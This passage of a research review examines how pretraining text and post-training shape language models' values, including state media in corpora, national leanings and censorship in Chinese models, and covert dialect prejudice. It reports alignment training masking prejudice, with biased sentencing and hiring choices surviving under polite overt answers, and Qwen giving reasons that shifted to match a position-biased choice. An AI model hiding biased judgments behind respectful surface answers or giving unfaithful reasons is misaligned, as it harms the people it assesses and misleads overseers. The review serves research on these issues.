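In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured this ratio at each stage between the Llama 3.1 70B base model and the finished Tülu 3 assistant. The models predicted how real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries answered six questions, using short descriptions of the respondents. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the people's answers. Western countries here are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

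| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final model | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about half of the overall spread, and the later stages restored little of it. The loss was much greater for countries such as Nigeria, Ethiopia and Indonesia, which created a gap that the base model didn't have. Most of the other chat models that Ziaei tested had a similar gap, but Qwen 3.5 9B had hardly any, so tuning doesn't necessarily cause one.

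Some of the base model's variety was probably noise and didn't reflect who believes what. Its predictions varied more than the real answers, and all four versions were less accurate than always choosing the most common answer to each question, which would have been right 52.6 percent of the time.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. The researchers had three base models and their tuned versions play members of different American groups, such as Republicans or people with high incomes, in interviews about the economy. For every group, the base models' answers were closer to the real distribution than the tuned models' answers were. But by one of the two measures, the base models beat an even split across the options only about half the time, which again suggests a lot of randomness.

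But random answers would not reproduce the differences between groups, and the base models reproduced them fairly well. The differences in their answers had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with the real ones and were about 70 percent as large. The tuned models exaggerated the real differences roughly twofold. Like stereotypes, tuning made members of each group sound more alike and the groups sound more different from each other.

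When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer, two of the three tuned models gave better estimates than their base versions. A model can therefore retain knowledge of minority opinions even if its answers rarely reflect them.

After tuning, a single answer may even contain more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that Llama 2's base model usually answered contested questions with yes or no, while the chat version's answers varied less between attempts but more often presented both sides. This change could be an improvement for someone asking about a moral dispute, but it is a serious error when a researcher uses the model to simulate a population.

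The training data seem to matter as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that versions of Olmo 3 trained with the same sequence of methods but different data lost different amounts of output variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that about 3,000 examples of survey answers were enough to bring the variety of four models' answers close to human levels.

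Ziaei found the opposite after training Tülu 3 further on survey data, which reduced its spread to 0.50. One likely reason is that Ziaei used DPO, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another, and measured only the model's top choice for each respondent. Sampling more randomly barely increased the spread, so DPO itself had probably concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer answers.

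Some of the lost views are ones few developers would want an assistant to express. One survey question asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Ziaei's further-trained model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's predictions didn't vary either. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. A chat model should presumably answer 1 when asked for its own view, but predicting the same answer for every Kenyan is inaccurate.

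## Does a model's view of governments come from its training text or its developer?

Many governments own or control news outlets whose output ends up in the web text that models learn from. A model could pick up a government's flattering account of itself from this text in pretraining. It could also pick up a national leaning from its developer in post-training.

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about where a model's view of governments comes from. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments already influence commercial models through the training text, including models from companies those governments have no power over. Bladon and Bent argue that preferences between countries originate in post-training.

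### Scripted news in a Chinese web corpus

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body, sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as ordinary news. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the combined collection state-coordinated media.

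They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

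About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64 percent is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares documents that reuse state wording with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for reused Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

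Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked official websites would therefore fail to remove most of this text.

Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from these media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed the views they express.

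### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To test the effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B on Chinese text. This model suited the experiment because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on articles that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that shared wording with state-coordinated media.

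The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400. They used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. They then turned every saved version into a simple assistant by fine-tuning it on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English.

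The comparison model was the original Llama 2 with this instruction tuning but no extra Chinese text. All the models answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o should have picked each model's answer about half the time.

After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Summaries of the model's answers to two of the questions show the changes after 64,000 examples.

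| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a socialist democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
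| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The comparison between the two kinds of news matters most because both cover similar subjects in the same language. Scripted articles had a larger effect, so exposure to Chinese news alone doesn't explain the result. But the ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable, even though they contained no known state-coordinated text. Chinese people may write more warmly about their own country, and censors may also have removed criticism from those pages.

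A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much, so many small differences could produce a rate of 80 percent. But scripted news again had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer separately. The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

The partisan pretraining experiments of Feng and colleagues left open whether a leaning from text would survive assistant training. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, one did survive, at least through a short round of supervised fine-tuning in another language. Translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese weakened the effect of the scripted news, and more extensive training in Chinese might weaken it further. The experiment also didn't include preference optimisation, which commercial developers use heavily.

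There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect in a commercial model. As in Feng and colleagues' experiments, the new text came at the end of pretraining, which probably exaggerated its effect. Llama 2's original training data also contained little other Chinese text to counteract it. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

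### The same question in two languages

The scripted news affected Llama's answers in Chinese more than its answers in English. It also had a strong effect in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and a smaller one in Korean. If the same thing has happened to commercial models, they should be more favourable to China's government when a user writes in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt language each came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for questions about other countries.

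With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results.

A gap between languages could also arise because people write more warmly about their own country in their own language, whoever controls the press. To test this, the researchers compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their main language's speakers. If national pride explained the gap, answers to Danish prompts should be as favorable to Denmark as answers to Turkmen prompts are to Turkmenistan.

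The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models answered questions about its government in its own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were similar to those in English or slightly more critical. This trend didn't appear for questions about the United States or China in the same languages, so the languages of authoritarian countries don't simply produce more positive answers about everything.

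The comparison is still correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Post-training could also contribute to the gap between languages. If a company trains its assistant mostly on English examples, its English answers might become more critical of authoritarian governments while its answers in other languages stay closer to the pretraining text. State media would then explain the favourable answers in Turkmen, but post-training would explain part of the gap between those answers and the English ones.

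The commercial models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, so Waight and colleagues repeated the audits on current ones for a companion website. They describe the results in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. The newer models completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones did, and all were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models this way, but they expect some to try.

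### State media from 136 countries

A dataset released in October 2026 gives a better idea of how much pretraining text in other languages comes from state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public pretraining corpora, for pages from state-funded or state-run outlets. They found 118 million in 114 languages. They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but distinguish editorially independent outlets from government-controlled ones.

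| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

These figures fit the 37-country comparison. A model that learns Turkmen, where the total is 8.3 percent, gets a sizeable share of its text from a few governments' outlets. Li and colleagues did not directly test whether models are more favourable to a government when its controlled outlets supply more of the text in its language.

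Chinese state media make up only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages, far less than the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora, and Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies of the wording elsewhere. Twelve percent of 1.64 percent is about 0.2 percent, so the results may be closer than they look. Counting only official websites can therefore greatly understate how far state-written text has spread.

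In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Most of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, so their pages disappeared from the corpus. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, which counts Voice of America as controlled throughout. With 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. State media of any kind never made up more than about 0.6 percent of the English pages.

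State media can also reach an assistant after training, if the assistant searches for documents before it answers. Li and colleagues gave four older models articles from the countries involved in territorial disputes. Articles from one country's outlets shifted the answers towards that country's claims, and its English-language articles, written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. A user who saw such an answer couldn't tell whether the leaning came from the search results or the model.

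### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three came from Western companies (Mistral from France, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States) and four came from China (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4).

The researchers wrote 79 scenarios, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, covering 13 kinds of dispute that included border skirmishes, cyberattacks and trade pressure. They filled in the names of China and seven other countries, which gives 28 pairs. The model had to choose A or B, and the score is the log-odds of choosing China, averaged over both orders of the countries. A positive score means the model favours China.

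Each model answered two questions about each scenario: which country acted more justifiably, and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name it in answer to the first question but not the second. If it names China both times, it may only be reacting to the word "China". The *coherence filter* therefore kept a scenario only if the preference reversed between the two questions in at least 70 percent of the 42 combinations of model and prompt language.

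Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed, but a looser threshold of 50 percent kept 75 and did not change the direction of any effect. On the 31 scenarios, the Chinese models had the following scores in English.

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | 2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

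Post-training made all three Western models less favourable to China, by 0.72 to 2.04 log-odds. Their chat versions scored −0.96 (Llama), −1.01 (Gemma) and −2.77 (Mistral).

Qwen changed the most. Its odds rose about 21-fold (e^3.06 = 21.3), from slightly below even in the base model to about 18 to 1 in the chat model (log-odds of 2.91, and e^2.91 = 18.4). Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 is the chat model's odds, not the size of the change.

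Several checks suggest that Qwen's preference doesn't depend only on how the prompt is worded. The preference kept the same direction under three other wordings of the question. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference, from a score of 3.09 to 1.37, but didn't remove it. A Chinese-sounding name was enough to produce the preference even when Qwen had no facts to recall, as it favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over another called Bretherland.

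The preference was much weaker when Qwen first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning. The score fell to 0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and Qwen's final choices favoured China about as often as the other country. Qwen tended to choose whichever country was option B, and its written reasons changed to match that choice. A user who described one of these incidents to Qwen might therefore notice no consistent support for China.

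### How much do the seven pairs prove?

In every model except Yi, six of the seven, post-training moved the score in the direction Bladon and Bent expected based on the developer's home country. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5 percent of the time (p = 0.125), which is too often to rule out chance. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but that result depends on all seven shifts being measured reliably.

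The results for two of the seven models are doubtful. Unlike the other six, GLM's base model already had strong preferences between countries, and post-training weakened them. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's developer had already included instruction data in pretraining. Mistral's base model gave the answers A and B a combined probability of only 0.0004, and its chat version gave them 0.09. Without GLM, five of six models moved as expected (p = 0.22), and without both GLM and Mistral, four of five did (p = 0.38).

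The Western results also don't show that developers favour their own countries. The chat model from Mistral, a French company, tended to side against France when prompted in English (a score of −1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (0.45). The Western models do share a less favourable view of China, but that could have come from annotators or example answers as easily as from national loyalty.

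The clearest finding is therefore about Qwen. Its base model put over 99 percent of its probability on valid answers and was still close to neutral. Bladon and Bent say Qwen's pretraining data was mainly Chinese, so if Chinese text alone were enough to produce a preference for China on these questions, the base model should have shown one. The base model might still have had a preference that a forced choice didn't reveal. We don't know whether larger models behave the same way.

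Studies of finished assistants also find differences by the developer's country. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how positive the descriptions were. The results varied with the developer's region and the prompt language, but also among American models and among Chinese ones. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) treats the link between a developer's country and its model's views as an association rather than a causal effect, because companies' models also differ in size and training method. Companies also use different pretraining text, so comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of post-training.

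### Topics the Chinese government restricts

Bladon and Bent left out subjects on which a Chinese developer has legal reasons to intervene, such as Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the legal restrictions to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content, which require companies to filter content and penalise those that don't.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. These differences shrank on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in model quality can't fully explain them. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the prompt language mattered less than where the model came from. Pan and Xu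 caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

*R1dacted* (2025) calls this pattern local censorship, in which a model avoids topics that comparable models will discuss. It contrasts this with refusals that nearly all developers agree on, such as refusing to give detailed plans for terrorism. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's written reasoning could contain sensitive information that its final answer left out. This suggests that later training had restricted the answer without erasing the knowledge.

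*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the chat model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The trained model also matched the chat model on other subjects, but not on prompts about topics sensitive in China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such failure. Qwen's post-training therefore seems to have changed how the model handles these topics specifically, although the experiment can't show that Alibaba intended this.

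Restrictions like these can spread to other developers' models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which DeepSeek R1's avoidance of political topics persisted across languages and passed to models trained on its answers. A company outside China that trains a model on R1's answers could therefore reproduce the restrictions unintentionally.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of answers to English prompts presented an issue in the Chinese government's terms. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, so counting only refusals would not have revealed this difference.

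### How both studies can be right

Waight and colleagues compare a chat model's answers in two languages, so their comparison can't show effects that post-training has equally in both. Bladon and Bent's main comparison is between a base model and its chat version in English, which leaves out anything that pretraining contributed to both versions.

For example, suppose state media make a model 1 point more favourable to China when the prompt is in Chinese, and a Chinese developer's post-training adds 3 points in every language. A team that compared languages would measure only the 1-point effect, and a team that compared the base and chat versions in English would measure only the 3-point effect, so they would get different results without either making a mistake.

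Some of the evidence fits this additive picture. In the study of vision-language models, Chinese prompts multiplied the odds of an answer in the government's terms by 3.67, and the increase was nearly constant across model families, regardless of their country of origin. A developer can also matter in both languages. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese.

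*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it found almost no propaganda in R1's English answers. In Chinese, R1 produced about one and a half times as much propaganda as OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. An answer can be more favourable than GPT-4o's without being slanted enough for a judge to call it propaganda.

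Bladon and Bent's own data also contain a sign of influence from the pretraining text. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the prompt was in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81 log-odds. The chance of all seven moving the same way at random is under 2 percent. But the average shift was only about 0.3, and the Chinese scenarios imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which may have prompted the models to continue in that style. Among the chat models, five became more favourable to China in Chinese, but Qwen and Baichuan became less so.

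The kind of question probably matters as well. Waight and colleagues asked open-ended questions about leaders and institutions, which state media repeatedly describe in the same phrases. Bladon and Bent asked models to judge an invented incident between two countries, for which there are no stock phrases. So a model may learn from state media how to describe a government without learning to take that government's side in every conflict.

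On the current evidence, training text better explains why an American assistant describes China's government more favorably in Chinese, while post-training better explains Qwen's preferences in English and which topics Chinese models avoid. How much each contributes to a given answer is still unclear.

### An experiment that could settle it

Bladon and Bent suggest testing a model such as OLMo after each training stage, which would show at which stage its view of China changes. But OLMo's developer is American, so this test couldn't show what a Chinese developer's post-training does.

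A more decisive experiment would vary the pretraining text and the post-training separately. Researchers would pretrain two models on the same multilingual corpus, but remove state-coordinated Chinese text for one of them. They would then fine-tune one copy of each model on answers from a Chinese assistant such as Qwen, and another copy on an American assistant's answers to the same prompts. Finally, they would run both teams' tests in Chinese and English on the four resulting assistants and the two base models.

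If a model's view of China comes from its training text, assistants that share a corpus should have similar views, whereas if it comes from post-training, the similarity should be among assistants that learned from the same answers. If the two effects add together, the corpus should mainly affect answers in Chinese, while fine-tuning should affect answers in both languages.

The researchers would have to identify state text by its wording, since so little of it is on official websites. Even then, they could only remove what the government had published, not restore criticism that censors had deleted or that people never dared to write. The experiment would therefore probably underestimate how much a government's control of the media affects a model.

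## Which prejudices does alignment training hide rather than remove?

Post-training can teach a chat model to speak respectfully about a group without changing how it judges members of that group. Researchers check for this by comparing two kinds of test. An *overt* test names the group, for example by asking what African Americans are like. A *covert* test only implies it, for example by showing the model a message in African American English and asking about the writer. A prejudice is masked if training removes it from the overt test but not the covert one. Most of the evidence concerns race in the United States.

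### One message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) borrows a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear speakers of two dialects and judge their character. The study uses 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

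They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of various adjectives. The prompt never mentions race and the versions mean the same thing, so the difference in probabilities must come from the dialect.

The adjectives came from a series of surveys, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the five words that best described an ethnic group. In all 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the words most associated with African American English were more negative than those people chose in 1933. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". On the overt test, its top five for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

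The researchers also asked the models to make decisions about the writers. The jobs that the models associated most with standard English, such as professor and economist, mostly required a degree. Those they associated most with African American English included cook and guard. In invented criminal trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of those who used African American English and 22.8 percent of those who used standard English.

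### Before and after human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback had changed, since OpenAI used it to train only the later model. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: top adjectives | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
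| Overt: favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: top adjectives | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Covert: favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The journal version gives the first score as 0.22, but the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives it as −0.22. Only the negative value is consistent with the reported test statistic.

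The overt stereotypes improved greatly, while the strength of the covert ones rose slightly, from 0.153 to 0.187, which was not a statistically significant change. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for that change of about −0.03 to 0.10. With only nine prompts, a real improvement could have gone undetected, but probably not a large one. The gap between the two tests widened because the overt results improved, and there is no clear evidence that the covert ones got worse.

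These models are now several generations old. They also differ in more than human feedback, since OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model. The comparison shows that covert prejudice remained in a model trained with human feedback, but it can't isolate the effect of that feedback.

### Word associations

A second kind of covert test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of words and told them to write one of two labels, such as "black" or "white", after each. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

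The score is calculated by finding the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype, adding the two shares and subtracting 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum. If a model labels eight negative words and two positive ones "black", and the other six positive words "white", its score is 8/10 + 6/6 − 1 = 0.8. In one example, GPT-4 labelled all eight negative words "black" and all eight positive words "white", which scores 1. Yet on a standard benchmark of ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time.

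Across eight chat models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations on implicit tests for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, in contrast to the models' results on explicit tests. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. But without the base models' scores, neither result shows what post-training changed.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B, which had the same pretraining. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". The implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself.

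| Test | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score 0 percent on the first test and 50 percent on the second, so post-training reduced explicit bias and increased implicit bias. Some of the increase may come from the chat model following the instructions more consistently, which would strengthen a preference the base model already had.

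It is less clear that the preference is about race. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the chat model's implicit score was 38.5 percent, below chance. When they stated that the words were colours, the score was 93.6 percent, almost the same as in the original test. Activity inside the smaller Llama 3 8B also suggested that its chat version tended to represent the two words as colours, while its base version represented both meanings about equally.

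Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging what users see, but a model that links the colour black with guilt isn't necessarily prejudiced against Black people. This weakens some of Bai and colleagues' most striking results, which used the word "black". Bai and colleagues found less bias with African and Arab names than with "black", though it didn't disappear.

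### Tests on newer models

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with 15 stereotypes that had previously shown consistent bias. They ran each model family with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
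| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in two model families and made no significant difference in the others. It did not change associations between non-social words, such as the link between "cause" and bad things. One explanation is that reasoning helps some models detect that a question involves a stereotype and apply what they learned in post-training. Apsel and Jones caution that the models might only be doing better on this particular test.

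Dialect prejudice also appears in newer models, but the contrast with overt tests is less consistent. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same tweet pairs on 12 traits. All three rated the African American versions less favourably. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and generally larger when they compared the two versions directly.

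Naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies tested overt prejudice differently. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues added a dialect label to a tweet that the model could still read. A chat model may have learned to praise a group by name without learning to rate its dialect fairly. The models also rated the tweets rather than their writers, so a low score for "sophistication" could partly reflect informal language.

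A user can also state their identity or reveal it through dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others stated no identity but phrased the instruction in African American, Singaporean or standard English.

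Gemma failed to complete the sentence far more often when the user said he was Black. It evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, in 630 of about 2,200 responses, compared with 116 when the instruction was in African American English. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses safety filters that a stated identity triggers. But Gemma evaded the task only 95 times when the instruction was in standard English with no stated identity, so African American English did not reduce evasions. The difference seems to come mainly from the stated identity. Some evasions may also have been confusion about an unfinished sentence, since only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals.

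### Why direct questions aren't enough

We should expect masking if post-training examples mostly cover direct questions. Suppose a developer rewards respectful answers to 500 questions that name a racial group, and none of the examples contains dialect. The model can get the full reward by learning to be complimentary whenever a prompt names a race. Nothing in the examples makes "lazy" less likely after a tweet in African American English, and preference optimisation discourages changes that don't increase the reward.

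Hofmann and colleagues make a similar argument about real training data. Developers filter out openly racist text and reward models for avoiding it, but common human-feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally. Pretraining text also includes parodies of African American English that filters may not flag as racist.

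Adding the missing examples, which should help if their absence is the cause, had mixed results in one experiment. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This narrowed the gap between the versions on about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it on eight of the 12 traits when the model compared them side by side. So even training aimed directly at a covert prejudice may not carry over to a slightly different task.

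Sun and colleagues had more success with the word test. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, which reduced its implicit bias from 97.3 to 42.4 percent. The fine-tuning works by making the model recognise that race is involved, in effect turning a covert test into an overt one. It is unclear whether the same approach would help with dialect.

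*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) changed the model's internal activity instead. Its method computes the average difference in activity between texts in the two dialects, then adds that difference to the model's activity as it runs. This made six chat models more likely to continue African American English text in the same dialect, and worked better than prompting or fine-tuning. But the tests measured only which dialect the models tended to write in, not their assumptions about people who use African American English.

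### Does an association matter if decisions don't change?

A covert association might just be knowledge of a stereotype. Someone who can name the stereotype about women and science doesn't necessarily act on it, and the word test gives a model little besides stereotypes to base its answers on. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise stereotypes. On this view, an association counts as a value only if it affects how the model treats people.

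The evidence on adjectives alone is fairly weak. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on sentences from possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17 percent more likely after African American English than after standard English (a log difference of 0.154). But the dialect effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue. For roommates, African American English also made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, which is hard to explain as a simple stereotype.

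Decision tests give better evidence. Bai and colleagues had models write profiles of two people and then assign them to different roles. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. Each one-point increase in its word-association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. However, GPT-4 did the word-association and decision tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced the decision that followed.

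The bias was weaker when GPT-4 was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes about 91 percent of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, and every time when asked about humanities. Together with Kondapally and colleagues' results, this suggests that covert prejudice matters most when a model ranks people, as an employer might ask it to do with job applicants.

The objection therefore holds for word associations on their own, but not for the decisions about jobs and criminal cases. Those decisions are still artificial, since no court would convict someone based on one unrelated tweet. This makes the size of the effect in real use uncertain.

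### Political leanings

None of these studies measured left-right leanings. Haq and Saldías included political topics, but they recorded refusals, similarity to a reference text and negativity. The closest evidence is Tam's finding that partisan knowledge survived tuning in Llama 3.1 8B, but that doesn't show whether the knowledge affects the model's judgements in ordinary use.

A comparable political test could ask a model to choose between two equally qualified job applicants. In the overt version, each application would name a party. In the covert version, one applicant would mention working on the "estate tax" and the other on the "death tax", a name that American conservatives use for the same tax. Researchers would need to run both versions on both the base model and the chat model. If the base model favoured one side in both versions and the chat model did so only in the covert one,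 post-training would have hidden a political leaning.

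## Which stage of post-training changes a model's values, and why?

Most of the comparisons so far are between a base model and a finished assistant, so they can't show which stage of post-training caused the difference. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation change a model in different ways, and their mathematics suggests how each can affect its leanings.

### Copying answers and reweighting them

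Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the proportions of views in its example answers. Suppose a model supports a policy in 80 percent of its answers and opposes it in the rest. Developers then fine-tune it on answers to the same question, of which 30 percent support the policy and the rest oppose it. With enough training, in the ideal case, the model will support the policy 30 percent of the time, regardless of how often it did before.

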